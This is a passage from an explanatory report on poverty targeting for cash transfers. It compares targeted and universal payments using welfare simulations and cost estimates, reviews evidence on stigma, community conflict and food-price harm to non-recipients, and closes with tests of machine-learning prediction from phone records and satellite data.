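Hanna and Olken applied this method, with s set to 3, to surveys of 263,705 Indonesian and 46,305 Peruvian households from 2010 and 2011. They based each simulated programme's budget on a real one. For Indonesia they used about $1.83 billion a year, based on BLT, the emergency cash payment that the government made when fuel prices rose. For Peru they used $274 million, based on Juntos. They then raised the cut-off from selecting nobody to selecting everybody, each time dividing the same budget equally among the selected households. When everybody was selected, they added back the money saved on targeting, which was 0.8 per cent of the budget in Indonesia and 1.7 per cent in Peru.

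Welfare was highest at fairly narrow coverage:

| | Indonesia | Peru |
|---|---|---|
| Target group, as a share of households | 33% | 28% |
| Coverage that gave the highest welfare | 19% | 18% |
| Share of the target group missed at that coverage | 58% | 52% |
| Share missed even with perfect selection | 42% | 36% |
| Recipients outside the target group | 26% | 26% |

Hanna and Olken found that narrow targeting produced much higher welfare than a universal payment, with similar results when they set s to 1 or 5. Each recipient in the best programme got more than five times what a universal payment would have provided. They think even a badly targeted programme could do better than a universal one. BLT in 2008 was still far from universal, though it paid about a third of the households outside its target group, compared with about 7 per cent under the best programme. Juntos was close to the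 best level.

The best programme misses more than half of the households it is meant for, so the exclusion error is a poor guide to a programme's value. With a fixed budget, adding a household means paying less to existing recipients, who are poorer on average than the next household on the list. Past a certain point, their loss in welfare exceeds the new household's gain. A government that cared mainly about leaving nobody out would choose a much higher cut-off, but it would have to pay the poorest less.

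Hanna and Olken's results also depend on conditions that suit targeting. Their formulas were more accurate than those for Africa, where Brown and colleagues found that a basic income reduced poverty about as much as a formula did. Like other simulations on survey data, Hanna and Olken's doesn't account for missing or out-of-date registrations, so errors in practice will probably be larger.

In a rich country, a universal payment leaves the better-off with less extra money than the poor, because the government recovers part of it through income tax. Where most people pay no income tax, a household at the 70th centile keeps as much of the payment as one at the 5th. Income taxes on people and companies, together with import duties, supply about 42 per cent of tax revenue in low- and middle-income countries. Most of the rest comes from taxes on consumption, which take roughly the same proportion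 from everyone. These taxes can recover more from households that spend more, but they don't concentrate the benefit on the very poor.

Targeting works like a tax on income. If a family's chance of a transfer falls as it gets richer, it can expect to lose part of any gain in income. The expected loss per extra dollar is the payment multiplied by the rate at which the chance of selection falls as income rises. A more accurate formula makes that chance fall more steeply. When Hanna and Olken doubled the random error in their predictions, the implied tax fell for poor households and rose somewhat for middle-income ones. Better prediction could therefore discourage work more, although they say researchers still need to establish how much people respond. Their review of seven randomised trials of government cash transfers found no systematic evidence that receiving the money made people work less.

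### Unequal treatment of equals

When a formula makes mistakes, one household is paid and another that is just as poor is not. Economists call equal treatment of people in the same position horizontal equity. Hanna and Olken measured it by comparing each household with those within 5 centiles of it in actual consumption. They calculated the share of these households that had the same result as the household itself, paid or unpaid, and averaged that share over all households.

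When the cut-off was loose enough to pay 30 to 40 per cent of the households outside the target group, near-equals got different results about 20 per cent of the time in Peru and 30 per cent in Indonesia. At those cut-offs the programmes would cover roughly half of all households, and a lottery with the same coverage would treat near-equals differently 50 per cent of the time. The formula therefore removed about three-fifths of the lottery's arbitrariness in Peru and two-fifths in Indonesia. A universal transfer removes all of it, but a programme that pays almost nobody removes nearly all of it too, so equal treatment alone is not a sufficient goal.

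The welfare sum doesn't include this unfairness. If two families consume $2 a day and only one gets a payment, the total is lower than if they had shared the money, because each extra dollar adds less welfare than the one before. The arbitrary choice between the families doesn't lower the total any further. Hanna and Olken regard unequal treatment as the main drawback of targeting, and warn that it can cause serious political trouble, as it did when Indonesian villagers protested over the 2008 lists. How much welfare a society should give up to avoid it is a moral question that can't be settled by simulation.

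### The price of nearly ending extreme poverty

A simulation can also fix the goal and look for the cheapest way to reach it. In *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues (2026) estimated the cost of cutting extreme poverty to 1 per cent in every country they studied. They used surveys from 34 countries that are home to 76 per cent of the world's extremely poor people. The team included Niehaus, the co-founder of GiveDirectly. They defined extreme poverty as living on less than $2.15 a day in 2017 purchasing-power dollars, and the rate across the 34 countries was 13 per cent.

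Sahoo and colleagues let the payment vary with the household's traits, rather than paying every selected household the same sum, and chose the amounts that would reduce the total poverty gap at the lowest cost. One more dollar to a household reduces the gap by a dollar if the household is still below the poverty line and by nothing if it is above. The expected reduction per dollar is therefore the probability that the household is still poor. The lowest-cost schedule gives each additional dollar to the households most likely to still be poor, until all recipients have the same probability of being poor. Households that started below that probability get nothing.

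For example, suppose that households with a tin roof live on between $1 and $3 a day, spread evenly. About 57 per cent of them are poor, and the average shortfall across the whole group is 33 cents. To leave only 5 per cent of them in poverty, the government must pay each household $1.05, over three times the average shortfall, because it can't tell which of them need the money. If households with a tiled roof live on between $2 and $6, the whole group gets nothing, because under 4 per cent of them are poor.

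To estimate the probabilities, the researchers fitted neural networks to between 40 and 420 traits per country. They used only traits that officials could plausibly check, left out ethnicity, religion and caste, and ran a held-out test on 40 per cent of each survey. Apart from Malawi, where they tried out their methods, they largely followed an analysis plan set in advance. The annual costs for the 34 countries, some of them calculated from the percentages in the study, are:

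| Policy | Annual cost | Compared with the best targeted policy |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect information about every household | $52 billion | about 25% |
| Best targeted policy, with varying payments | $211 billion | 100% |
| One fixed payment per country to selected households | about $293 billion | 139% |
| Varying payments based only on location | about $306 billion | 145% |
| Same payment to everyone in a country, set at the lowest sufficient level | about $370 billion | 175% |
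| $2.15 a day to everyone | about $1,110 billion | over 500% |

Targeting on traits therefore costs 4.0 times as much as perfect information would, but 19 per cent as much as a universal income at the poverty line. The second comparison overstates the savings from targeting, because even the poorest people consume something, so a universal payment doesn't need to be as large as the poverty line. The best targeted policy costs 57 per cent as much as the cheapest uniform payment that would meet the same goal in each country.

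The fixed payment, which is closer to existing practice, saves only about 21 per cent compared with the uniform one. An ordinary proxy means test selected households about as well as the paper's own rule if the fixed payment was large enough. With a payment equal to 20 per cent of the average consumption of the poor, roughly what Progresa and Pakistan's BISP have paid, no budget could reduce poverty very far. Much of the saving in the best policy therefore comes from varying the amounts rather than from identifying the poor more accurately.

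These results also depend on how ambitious the goal is. Cutting Togo's poverty rate from 28 to 1 per cent means leaving only about 4 per cent of the poor below the line, a much lower exclusion error than any targeted programme in the audits achieved. The government would have to pay everyone except the households that are almost certainly not poor. Policies for Togo that reduced poverty only slightly spent 20 per cent or less of their money on people who weren't poor or on giving poor people more than they needed to reach the line. As the goal approaches zero poverty, the cost approaches that of a universal income.

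### Where universal payments cost little more

The advantage of targeting varies greatly between countries. The best targeted policy cost between 1.3 and 14.7 times the poverty gap, with the highest ratios generally in countries where poverty is rare and the poor are hard to find. In some of the poorest countries, most people are below the poverty line, and a uniform payment cost little more than the best targeted one. One example from an earlier version of the study, by Sahoo and colleagues (2025), is Malawi, where 70 per cent of people were extremely poor. In that version, which covered 23 countries, the best targeted policy cost 52 per cent as much as uniform payments. The 2026 figure of 57 per cent is probably higher in part because the 11 added countries include some of the poorest, such as Burundi and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

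Geographic rules used only the region and, where the survey recorded it, whether a household lived in a town or the countryside. They cost 45 per cent more than rules using the full set of traits, but about 17 per cent less than a uniform payment in each country. Since everyone in an area gets the same amount, applicants gain nothing by hiding assets such as a television, and officials need no questionnaire. But like Brazil's municipal quotas, geographic rules disadvantage poor households in prosperous places.

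Satellite images are a possible substitute for the questionnaire. For Togo, Sahoo and colleagues matched 6,171 surveyed households to a Google dataset that summarises satellite observations of each place in 64 numbers. Reaching the 1 per cent goal with those numbers alone cost 18 per cent more than with the survey traits, but 24 per cent less than with a uniform payment. Using both together cost 6 per cent less than using the survey traits alone. The researchers tried seven sets of satellite data and reported the best, so the results may slightly overstate how well satellite data would work in practice.

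In this case, the questionnaire would cost about $16 million, at $7.93 per household, and save $272 million in transfers. But the programme would cost $1.5 billion a year, about 18 per cent of Togo's GDP. The much smaller Togolese programme discussed earlier would spend a far larger share of its budget on screening, so a free but less accurate substitute might well be the better choice there.

The poverty line matters more than most of these design choices. Using the World Bank's newer line of $3.00 a day in 2021 purchasing-power dollars raised the cost by 64 per cent, to $347 billion. The choice between reducing poverty and maximising welfare mattered very little. Spending the same budgets to maximise average log consumption (the welfare function with s = 1) gave a result only about 1 per cent better than the policy designed to close the poverty gap.

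These are estimates of what is technically possible. Sahoo and colleagues fitted and tested their rules on answers from a single survey round, so the costs hold only if a government surveys its people regularly. They assume that the transfers don't replace existing programmes, and they leave out delivery costs and any effect on prices or exchange rates. Some surveys were old, such as Sudan's from 2009, and household surveys tend to under-represent refugees and displaced people. They also extend the results to other countries and estimate that bringing the global rate down to 1 per cent would cost $304 billion a year, or 0.28 per cent of global GDP.

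### If the budget depends on who gets the money

Simulations with a fixed budget leave out the politics of setting that budget. During the American budget debate of 1995–96, Charles Rangel, a Democrat who represented Harlem, opposed cutting health benefits for rich pensioners, while the Republican Speaker, Newt Gingrich, wanted to cut them. Gelbach and Pritchett (1997) begin *More for the Poor Is Less for the Poor* with this apparent reversal of roles. They explain it by arguing that voters decide how much to spend, and may spend less on a programme that gives them nothing. Many scholars, including the economist Amartya Sen, had already raised the link between targeting and political support.

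Gelbach and Pritchett turned the idea into a model with poor, middle-income and rich people. A policymaker first splits the budget between a universal payment and one only for people with no income from formal work. Voters then choose the tax rate. The poor pay no tax and always want a higher rate, and the rich want a lower one, so the middle group's preferred rate wins. Middle-income voters support some tax because they might lose their jobs, because they care about the poor, or both.

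A policymaker who believes the budget is fixed will put everything into the targeted payment, since each dollar then goes further. But middle-income voters, who would get that payment only if they lost their jobs, respond by choosing a lower tax rate. In the model the budget shrinks so much that full targeting leaves the poor worse off than any other choice would. A policymaker who foresees the vote spends everything on the universal payment, and the budget, total welfare and the welfare of the poor all reach their highest level. Gelbach and Pritchett published a version of the paper in 2002 as *Is More for the Poor Less for the Poor?*

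The conclusion holds only if voters in the middle both pay the tax and stand to gain from the universal payment. In Indonesia, where most workers pay no income tax, a typical voter would weigh the transfer mainly against higher consumption taxes. Targeting can backfire in the model, but whether it does in practice depends on how much more voters would pay for a universal programme. The 2026 cost estimates suggest how much more they would need to pay. To reduce poverty to 1 per cent, a uniform payment would need a budget about 26 per cent larger than a fixed payment to selected households, and 75 per cent larger than the best targeted policy.

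The best-known evidence that voters respond in this way comes from a 1998 study by Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme, who compared 11 rich democracies using data from 1985. Countries that relied more on means tests spent less on social protection and reduced inequality less, which Korpi and Palme called the paradox of redistribution. They argued that means testing pushes the middle class to ally with the rich to hold down spending, whereas universal programmes unite it with the working class. Gugushvili and Laenen (2021) point out in *Two decades after Korpi and Palme's "paradox of redistribution"* that the original study lacked the data to test the links from programme design to class alliances and budgets.

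Later findings conflict. Kenworthy in 2011 and Marx and colleagues in 2013 repeated the analysis with newer data and concluded that the evidence had always been somewhat weak and the pattern no longer held. Brady and Bostic in 2015, whose sample included developing countries, and Jacques and Noël in 2018 measured universalism differently and found that the paradox still held. In opinion surveys, support for redistribution tends to be lower where benefits are more selective. But Gugushvili and Laenen found little sign that class alliances explain this, since class divisions are similar across different kinds of welfare state. They suggest that universal programmes may be more popular because they have more recipients, seem to work more fairly, and give people less reason to argue about who deserves help.

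Theda Skocpol argued that in the United States, targeted efforts such as pensions for single mothers and nineteenth-century poorhouses had failed, while old-age pensions for nearly everyone had succeeded. Robert Greenstein replied that when the Reagan administration cut social spending in the 1980s, most targeted programmes fared better than broader ones such as unemployment insurance. He thought targeted programmes could keep their support if they included working families on low incomes, served groups that voters sympathised with, such as children, and appeared to be effective.

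Even if the paradox is real, it gives limited support to a flat payment for everyone. The most redistributive countries in Korpi and Palme's study paid generous benefits that rose with earnings, which gave the middle class a large stake in the system. Korpi and Palme put countries that paid everyone low, equal benefits in a separate group and expected them to reduce inequality less. A universal basic income in a poor country would look more like those low, equal benefits.

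The argument also weakens where foreign donors pay. Cutting poverty to 1 per cent would cost an average of 16 per cent of GDP in the 34 countries, and Sahoo and colleagues doubt that many of them could raise all of it at home. Voters in donor countries receive nothing from either kind of programme, so making the programme universal would not give them a stake in it. In a poll in early 2026, 71 per cent of respondents in nine rich countries supported giving 0.5 per cent of their country's GDP directly to people in poor countries. The poll measured stated support and did not compare targeted with universal payments. Aid from rich countries has fallen sharply since 2023.

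## Surveys, interviews and natural experiments: stigma, resentment and harm to those left out

Welfare simulations count only the money that households receive, so they leave out any loss of dignity from being selected and any harm to neighbours who are not. Critics of targeting argue that both harms occur, often without separating three claims: that testing people and labelling them poor shames them, that shame or hassle keeps eligible people from claiming, and that selection divides communities. Researchers have studied these claims in different ways, and the evidence is much better for some than for others. Transfers can also raise food prices, which hurts families left out even if nobody feels shame or resentment.

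### Shame and relief among recipients

Poor people often feel ashamed before any programme reaches them. Robert Walker and colleagues (2013) interviewed people in poverty in seven countries, from Uganda to Norway, and heard accounts of shame in all seven. A transfer can relieve that shame by letting a family buy soap or school clothes, or add to it by marking the family as poor. Interviews with recipients alone can't easily separate the shame a programme causes from shame they already felt.

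Roelen (2017) notes that most research on shame comes from Europe and the United States. Roelen's 2019 review, *Receiving Social Assistance in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, found both good and bad effects of such assistance, but far too little research to judge which predominate.

Findings on mental health are similarly mixed. *Implications of Cash Transfer Programs for Mental Health Promotion among Families* reviews some studies that found transfers reduced depression and increased happiness, and others that found no link with depressive symptoms. Some of the disagreement may arise because the studies measured different things. One measured mothers' depression, for example, and another measured children's hopes for the future. In some interview studies, recipients felt less independent or felt that people around them looked down on them.

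Cash transfers can bring recipients social as well as financial relief. In Zimbabwe, residents spoke well of a community-led programme for vulnerable children. One woman said that some people "did not socialize with other people because they were poor", and that this had changed. But *Social acceptability and perceived impact of a community-led cash transfer programme* describes recipients whose neighbours had stopped greeting them, which the recipients put down to jealousy.

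Very few studies directly compare stigma under targeted and universal schemes. Standing has argued that universal benefits strengthen solidarity and may even foster national pride, but Devereux and colleagues point out that no data support this. In a village in south central China, stigma differed greatly between two national schemes. Dibao tops up the incomes of families below a local line, and Wubao supports people who can't work and have no family to look after them. Stigma seems to depend on a programme's design, but since neither scheme is universal, the comparison doesn't show how much stigma a universal scheme would remove.

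### Shame and hassle as reasons not to claim

People may claim a benefit even when it carries a stigma. China's Dibao benefit has high take-up, although officials target it poorly and have a lot of informal discretion. *Shame, stigma and the take-up of social assistance* (2016), based on fieldwork in rural China, describes claimants coping with both the stigma of being poor and the stigma of abusing the system. The two conflict, because a family can avoid suspicion of cheating only by presenting itself as poor.

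The best measurements of whether stigma deters people come from rich countries. Between August 2024 and May 2025, Jessica Lasky-Fink, Heidi Wallace and Elizabeth Linos ran four survey experiments with more than 11,000 people in the United States. They distinguished society's view of claimants, claimants' view of themselves, and two kinds of expected stigma, including the expectation of bad treatment. Among people on low incomes, willingness to claim was 8.3 to 18.8 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in stigma, according to Harvard Kennedy School. This association may not be causal, because people who already disliked the idea of claiming may also have reported more stigma. People who say they are willing to claim may also not apply.

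The psychological burden of applying that Alatas and colleagues estimated in Indonesia may include shame, but they did not measure shame directly. Their estimate is what their model could not attribute to fares, waiting time or low chances of success, so it could also reflect distrust of officials or a tendency to put things off.

The effect of hassle is easier to demonstrate, since more people in the same experiment applied when the registration point was nearer. Both barriers matter less where enumerators interview every household at home, because a family can then exclude itself only by refusing the interview.

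### Conflict, trust and crime

Researchers have recorded resentment in many programmes. When Progresa began in Mexico, some parents who did not receive it resisted paying school fees and told the school to ask the recipients first. Others withdrew from community activities. Devereux and colleagues report that Michelle Adato heard of such problems in about 80 per cent of her focus groups and 75 per cent of interviews with doctors. She attributed part of the tension to residents not understanding why the programme had chosen only some households.

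*Disentangling the Relationship Between Social Protection and Social Cohesion*, the introduction to a collection of studies, cites Adato's focus groups in 70 Mexican communities as evidence for the opposite view, that transfers increased trust. It also cites research in Colombia, where recipients of a conditional transfer became more willing to cooperate with each other. Both views could be true if recipients grew closer to one another but further from their neighbours. The introduction describes the evidence as limited and scattered, because programmes seldom aim to improve cohesion and so seldom measure it.

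In *Can Mistargeting Destroy Social Capital and Stimulate Crime?* (2014), Cameron and Shah studied an Indonesian cash transfer that went to many of the wrong households. They linked the mistargeting to an increase in crime and a fall in participation in community groups. But the mistakes were not random, and villages where officials misallocated the money may already have had weaker trust or worse leadership. Other research suggests that conditional cash transfers may reduce crime, so if the Indonesian result is causal, the misallocation is a likelier explanation than the cash itself.

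In Chad, cash transfers angered people they had also helped. Della Guardia, Lake and Schnitzer (2022), in *Selective inclusion in cash transfer programs*, drew on interviews in villages where nearly everyone was poor but only 40 per cent of households received transfers. Some neighbours bought goods from recipients on credit and refused to pay. Others stopped buying from them or charged them higher prices, which made it harder for recipients to profit from the activities the programme supported.

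People left out also benefited. They sold more, rented land to recipients and sent their children to classrooms that recipients had helped to build. One of them, Sara, said the transfer "helped everyone" and had let her pay for her son's schooling. She also said it angered her to see recipients eat and buy soap while her family went hungry next door.

Survey figures from the same programme are harder to interpret. Schnitzer and colleagues report that, after it began, 85 per cent of households in the Logone Occidental region said there had been a conflict between local households in the past year, compared with 40 per cent in Bahr-el-Ghazal, another region in the programme. We can't tell from these figures whether the transfers caused the conflicts, because there are no figures from before the transfers and the two regions differ in many other ways.

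The evidence from Niger is better, because the researchers compared changes over time between groups. The share of households reporting any conflict in their community fell by 22 percentage points after the transfers began. The fall occurred among both recipients and non-recipients and under all three selection methods. Schnitzer and colleagues suspect that low coverage caused the tension in Chad, but Niger's programme had similar coverage, so coverage alone can't explain the difference.

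Anthropologists in Niger have heard more complaints than the survey's interviewers did. From late 2012, Jean-Pierre Olivier de Sardan and colleagues did fieldwork in local languages in 21 villages that received cash transfers, and found considerable discontent, especially over the selection of recipients. In *Cash Transfers in Context*, Olivier de Sardan and Piccoli argue that the institutions behind transfers promote the successes and play down the problems, which depend on local circumstances. The method may explain part of the difference, since villagers may be more open with a researcher who stays and speaks their language than with a survey interviewer. But fieldwork in a few villages can't show how common a complaint is across a country.

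Opinions on fairness differ just as widely. Schnitzer and colleagues asked people left out of seven programmes in four African countries what they thought of the selection. The share who considered it fair ranged from 38 per cent in a Senegalese programme with community-based selection to 90 per cent in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where selection was by lottery. People may find it easier to accept losing a lottery because the result doesn't reflect on whether their family deserves help, but the countries also differ in other ways.

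### Getting lucky on the computer

Many residents see a formula's results as a kind of lottery, too. In *Household targeting of social cash transfer programmes*, Ansell, Hemsteede and colleagues (2026) studied programmes in Malawi and Lesotho that combine a proxy means test with local input. They interviewed 93 people in 20 recipient households across three villages and held group discussions with young adults, half of them from households without a transfer.

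Local committee members in Lesotho identified the poorest households and were surprised when the list came back without some of them. In Malawi, a committee chair saw 57 people in the greatest need, but said "on the computer only 13 people got lucky". Many recipients also described themselves as lucky. One man in Lesotho compared his grant to a bag of maize that a visitor finds in his house, without knowing what he did to get it. People left out often suspected favouritism, for example towards the chief's relatives.

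Ansell and colleagues found some evidence that the lists were arbitrary. They applied Lesotho's formula to survey data they had collected about a year after the official assessment. Of the 14 households with children that scored as most vulnerable, only six received the grant, and the two with the lowest scores were not among them. Households also changed faster than the registry was updated. Of the eight recipient households in Nipuru, a village in Malawi, six gained or lost members within two years, and a seventh had moved in from another village.

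The sample is too small to show how widespread these views are, and the way researchers enter a village affects what people tell them. In one Malawian village, Ansell and colleagues relied on officials to suggest recipients for interview. Adults there were noticeably reluctant to criticise the programme, probably because they thought the researchers were connected with it. Children were more critical.

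Believing that selection is a matter of luck may reduce conflict between neighbours. One recipient said that when neighbours complained, recipients kept quiet because they had just been lucky. But families who think they were left out by bad luck have little reason to ask for a correction.

### How villages share the money out

Some villages partly undo the selection by sharing the payments. Nipuru's headman called a meeting and told recipients to choose at least one neighbour to share with, which also increased his own influence at no cost to himself. If each of the eight recipient households gave half its payment to a different non-recipient household, 16 of the village's 72 households would benefit, but the original eight would keep only half their payments.

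Families have their own expectations about how grants should be shared. After one elderly recipient in Nipuru died, her daughter Esther kept receiving the money and used it to improve her house. Esther's sisters argued that the grant had belonged to their mother and that all her children had a right to it. The family eventually agreed to split the payments equally once the house was finished. In Lesotho, residents thought it unfair for a family to benefit twice, so households that received the child grant were refused food aid, contrary to the rules.

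Sharing can also be a response to violence. Devereux and colleagues describe a Malawian programme that gave selected households coupons for farm supplies. Angry residents destroyed the coupons in one village, and in another someone murdered the community leader. Leaders then decided to distribute the benefits to everyone.

Indonesia's village leaders have to defend aid lists drawn up elsewhere. John McCarthy of the Australian National University combined household surveys and interviews with exercises in which villagers ranked one another by wealth. McCarthy reports in *Who gets help and why* (Devpolicy Blog, 2026) that PKH reached 44 per cent of the households that villagers considered poor in one case study and 23 per cent in another. Most families short of food received nothing. McCarthy attributes the resulting tension to the gap between the formula and local ideas of who deserves help.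 Village leaders informally redistributed aid to ease the tension. When the government removed 1.9 million recipients it had judged ineligible from the national list, many protested that they were victims of errors.

Sharing makes targeted programmes harder to evaluate, because a survey that records only who receives the official payment will count a family as excluded even if it gets money from a neighbour. A donor official in Malawi complained to Ansell and colleagues that sharing would make it harder to show that recipients benefited, and so weaken taxpayers' support. Lesotho's government, by contrast, argued for smaller transfers to more people, saying that "some bread is better than no bread".

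### When transfers raise food prices

The strongest evidence of harm to people left out comes from a randomised evaluation of Pantawid in the Philippines. Filmer, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Cash Transfers, Food Prices, and Nutrition Impacts on Ineligible Children*, found that the transfers raised the prices of perishable foods in some markets. Among young children in households that did not receive the transfers, stunting, or low height for their age, rose by 11 percentage points, an increase of 34 per cent. These figures imply a rate of about 32 per cent without the programme and 43 per cent with it. The effects persisted two and a half years after the programme began.

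Recipients spend part of the cash on foods such as eggs and fish, and remote markets can't quickly bring in more. Prices rise for everyone, but only recipients have extra money to cover the increase, so other families buy less of the protein that young children need to grow. The effects were larger in remote villages and where the transfers added more to village income, which fits this explanation. An earlier version of the paper, *Cash Transfers, Food Prices, and Nutrition Impacts on Nonbeneficiary Children*, estimated that the transfers raised village income by 15 per cent in a village with median coverage.

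Stephen Kidd argues that the extra stunting among non-recipients outweighed the improvement among recipients. Whether it did in any one village depends on the share of children living in recipient households. If half do, stunting among them would have to fall by 11 points to offset the harm to the others, but if three-quarters do, about 4 points would be enough. Kidd also attributes much of the harm to the exclusion of eligible families, which he puts at about 45 per cent. But the children in the study came from households that the programme had classed as ineligible, which would include better-off families as well as poor ones that the formula misjudged.

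Transfers hurt people outside the programme in some cases but not in others. The World Bank (2019) contrasts GiveDirectly's payments in Kenya, which stimulated the local economy, with Malawi's Social Action Fund, where food insecurity increased among non-recipients.

Paying everyone in a village would not stop prices from rising, but every family would have some extra money to help pay them. This would add relatively little to the cost where the formula already selects most households. If it selects 80 per cent, paying the rest the same amount would add a quarter to the cost of the transfers, less whatever the programme saved on screening. In Chad, where budgets can't cover all the poor, Della Guardia and colleagues similarly recommend concentrating the money in fewer places and paying everyone there. Schnitzer and colleagues agree that this would avoid tension within communities, but they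 don't know whether it would create tension between communities.

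## Tests of machine learning: better algorithms, phone records and satellite images

A more accurate formula would leave out fewer poor families and give their neighbours less reason to complain. Researchers have tried to build one by applying machine learning to the usual questionnaire answers. They have also tried replacing the questionnaire with phone records or satellite images, which cost far less to collect.

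### Better algorithms on the same questions

An ordinary regression gives each trait a single weight, but other methods are more flexible. A random forest, for example, averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts households by a series of questions. A tin roof can therefore count for more in a large family than in a small one.

*Retooling Poverty Targeting Using Out-of-Sample Validation and Machine Learning* (McBride and Nichols, 2018) argued that analysts were choosing formulas by how well they fitted the survey data, when a programme needs a formula that works on households outside the survey. McBride and Nichols chose theirs by its accuracy on households held out of the fitting, and averaged the predictions of many randomly varied models. Accuracy improved significantly, but the algorithm may account for only part of the gain because they also changed how the formula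 was chosen.

A later comparison, on households held out of the training data, found little benefit from the algorithm alone. For *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, Sahoo and colleagues trained neural networks to choose who should get a fixed payment. A proxy means test did about as well, and slightly better when the goal was to remove nearly all poverty. More survey data would help a little, since training on 10 per cent fewer households added about 1 per cent to the cost of cutting poverty to 1 per cent.

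Machine learning seems to help more when it also draws on new data. With new data, it cut the exclusion and inclusion errors from about 30 to 24 per cent in Costa Rica and from about 38 to 28 per cent in Colombia. The gains on standard data were modest. Another Costa Rican study, by Solís-Salazar and Madrigal-Sanabria in 2022, used information on occupations and appliances and balanced the two errors better than the traditional method.

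Gonzales Martinez and Cooray (2025), in *Enhancing Poverty Targeting with Spatial Machine Learning*, reported a larger gain for Indonesia. They used about 1.5 million records from national household surveys and counted the poorest 40 per cent as poor. They grouped neighbouring districts with similar spending and fitted a separate model to each group. By their account, this cut the exclusion error from 28 to 20 per cent.

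Those two figures come from different algorithms. The 28 per cent is for a linear regression, which still missed 28 per cent of the poor when fitted separately to each group of districts. The 20 per cent is for a Naive Bayes classifier, a simple method that treats each trait as independent evidence of poverty. About 43 per cent of the households the classifier selected were not poor, which implies that it selected roughly 56 per cent of all households, compared with 40 per cent for the original regression. If the original regression also selected 56 per cent, it would miss only about 13 per cent of the poor, by the bell-curve calculation used earlier for other formulas. The classifier's lower exclusion error therefore comes from selecting more households, and it probably ranked them worse than the regression did.

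No algorithm can tell apart two families who give identical answers, so better predictions for them would need new information.

### How phone-based prediction works

Mobile operators record the time, length and numbers involved in each call, the tower that carried it, and each purchase of credit. These records don't include what people said, but they can supply new information about who is poor, because richer people tend to use their phones differently from poorer ones.

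Researchers survey a sample of households to measure their consumption, and ask for their phone numbers and permission to use their records. A program then turns each person's records into hundreds or thousands of numbers, called features, such as the average length of a call, the number of different contacts and the number of towers the phone has used. The researchers fit a model that predicts consumption from these features and apply it to other subscribers. They often use gradient boosting, which builds small decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the trees before it.

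No single feature of phone records predicts consumption well. In Bangladesh, the feature most strongly correlated with consumption was the average amount of phone credit a person bought at a time, and the correlation was only 0.19. The choice of algorithm therefore matters more for phone records than for a questionnaire.

Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data*, ran the same tests in four countries. Gradient boosting and random forests predicted about equally well, and both generally beat lasso, a form of regression that drops traits which add little. Accuracy differed widely, with a correlation between predicted and actual household assets of 0.20 in Afghanistan, 0.42 in Malawi, 0.44 in Côte d'Ivoire and 0.59 in Togo.

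Phone records predicted consumption less well than assets, with correlations from 0.09 to 0.54. Correlations were close to zero for income and no higher than 0.17 for food security. Like the proxy means test, phone records therefore capture lasting wealth better than a recent misfortune. A change in someone's phone use could in principle reveal a sudden loss, but Aiken and colleagues could not test this because they had only one survey from each country.

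Part of the accuracy also comes from distinguishing urban from rural people. In Togo and Côte d'Ivoire, the correlation for assets was 0.44 to 0.60 nationally but only 0.32 to 0.37 among rural people, the usual candidates for a transfer.

The models need fairly little training data. Accuracy rose quickly over the first 1,000 to 2,000 people surveyed and then more slowly. However, Aiken and colleagues report that a model trained in one country doesn't work in another, so each country needs its own survey.

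### First uses in Togo and Afghanistan

Togo's government launched Novissi, an emergency cash transfer, in April 2020. Togo had no social registry and no time to build one during the pandemic. People applied by phone and received about $10 every two weeks through mobile money. At first the programme paid people around the capital whose voter registration listed an informal occupation, a rule that did not necessarily reach the poorest.

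Aiken, Bellue and colleagues helped Togo's government extend its Novissi cash programme to the countryside by choosing places first and then people (*Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, 2022). They started from a published map that uses satellite images to estimate the wealth of each 2.4 by 2.4 kilometre square. They averaged these estimates within each canton, the smallest administrative unit, to find the 100 poorest cantons. They then surveyed phone subscribers there and used phone records to predict which ones were poorest. The money covered about 60,000 people, 29 per cent of those in these cantons.

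The phone model reached 47 per cent of the poorest 29 per cent. Paying everyone in the poorest prefectures would have reached 39 per cent of them, and paying everyone in the poorest cantons, which are smaller districts, would have reached 33 per cent. Ranking people by their spending on calls and texts would have reached 32 per cent, little more than a lottery would have.

The phone model's score measures how well it reproduced the results of a proxy means test, so these figures don't show how many people with low consumption the programme reached. The researchers defined the poor by that test because interviewers could not measure consumption by phone. The test explained about 48 per cent of the variation in consumption.

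The researchers also simulated a national programme, using a survey that had measured consumption in person. The phone model reached 50 per cent of the poorest 29 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for choosing the poorest cantons and 52 per cent for paying agricultural workers. An up-to-date questionnaire formula reached 63 per cent. In the rural programme, the phone model had a larger lead over geographic selection because people in the poorest cantons live in similar places, so location is a weak guide to who is poorer.

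Models based on phone records also go out of date. When the model or the records were about 18 months old, the share of recipients who were poor fell by 10 to 14 per cent, nearly as much as the model had gained over geographic selection.

The Togolese programme used methods first tested in Afghanistan. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* studied 80 of the poorest villages in Balkh province, where community meetings and a follow-up survey had identified "ultra-poor" households for a government programme. The study matched 535 households to six months of phone records from one operator and calculated 797 features for each household.

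*Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of the field, reports a comparison of methods by the chance that each would rank a randomly chosen ultra-poor household as poorer than a randomly chosen one that was not ultra-poor. A lottery scores 0.5 on this measure and a perfect method scores 1. Phone records scored 0.68, an index of possessions 0.73 and measured consumption 0.71.

Phone records identified ultra-poor households almost as accurately as a consumption survey, partly because the programme did not define ultra-poverty by consumption. It looked for signs such as having no adult man with an income, depending on begging or women's domestic work, and owning no productive assets. The ultra-poor made up 27 per cent of the 535 households, but fewer than half of them were among the 27 per cent with the lowest consumption.

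### The comparison in Bangladesh

The most complete test comes from GiveDirectly's $300 payments in southern Bangladesh, in an area that hosts many Rohingya refugees. The budget covered the poorest 21 per cent of households. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken and colleagues, updated November 2025) compares a questionnaire, phone records and community meetings as ways of identifying these households, testing all three on the same population.

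The researchers measured the consumption of 5,006 households in 180 neighbourhoods. All four mobile operators in the area supplied five months of records, and the researchers used these to calculate 1,578 features per phone number. The questionnaire covered 45 traits. At the meetings, 12 to 25 residents ranked their neighbours as in the Indonesian experiment, knowing that the poorest 20 per cent would receive about $9 each.

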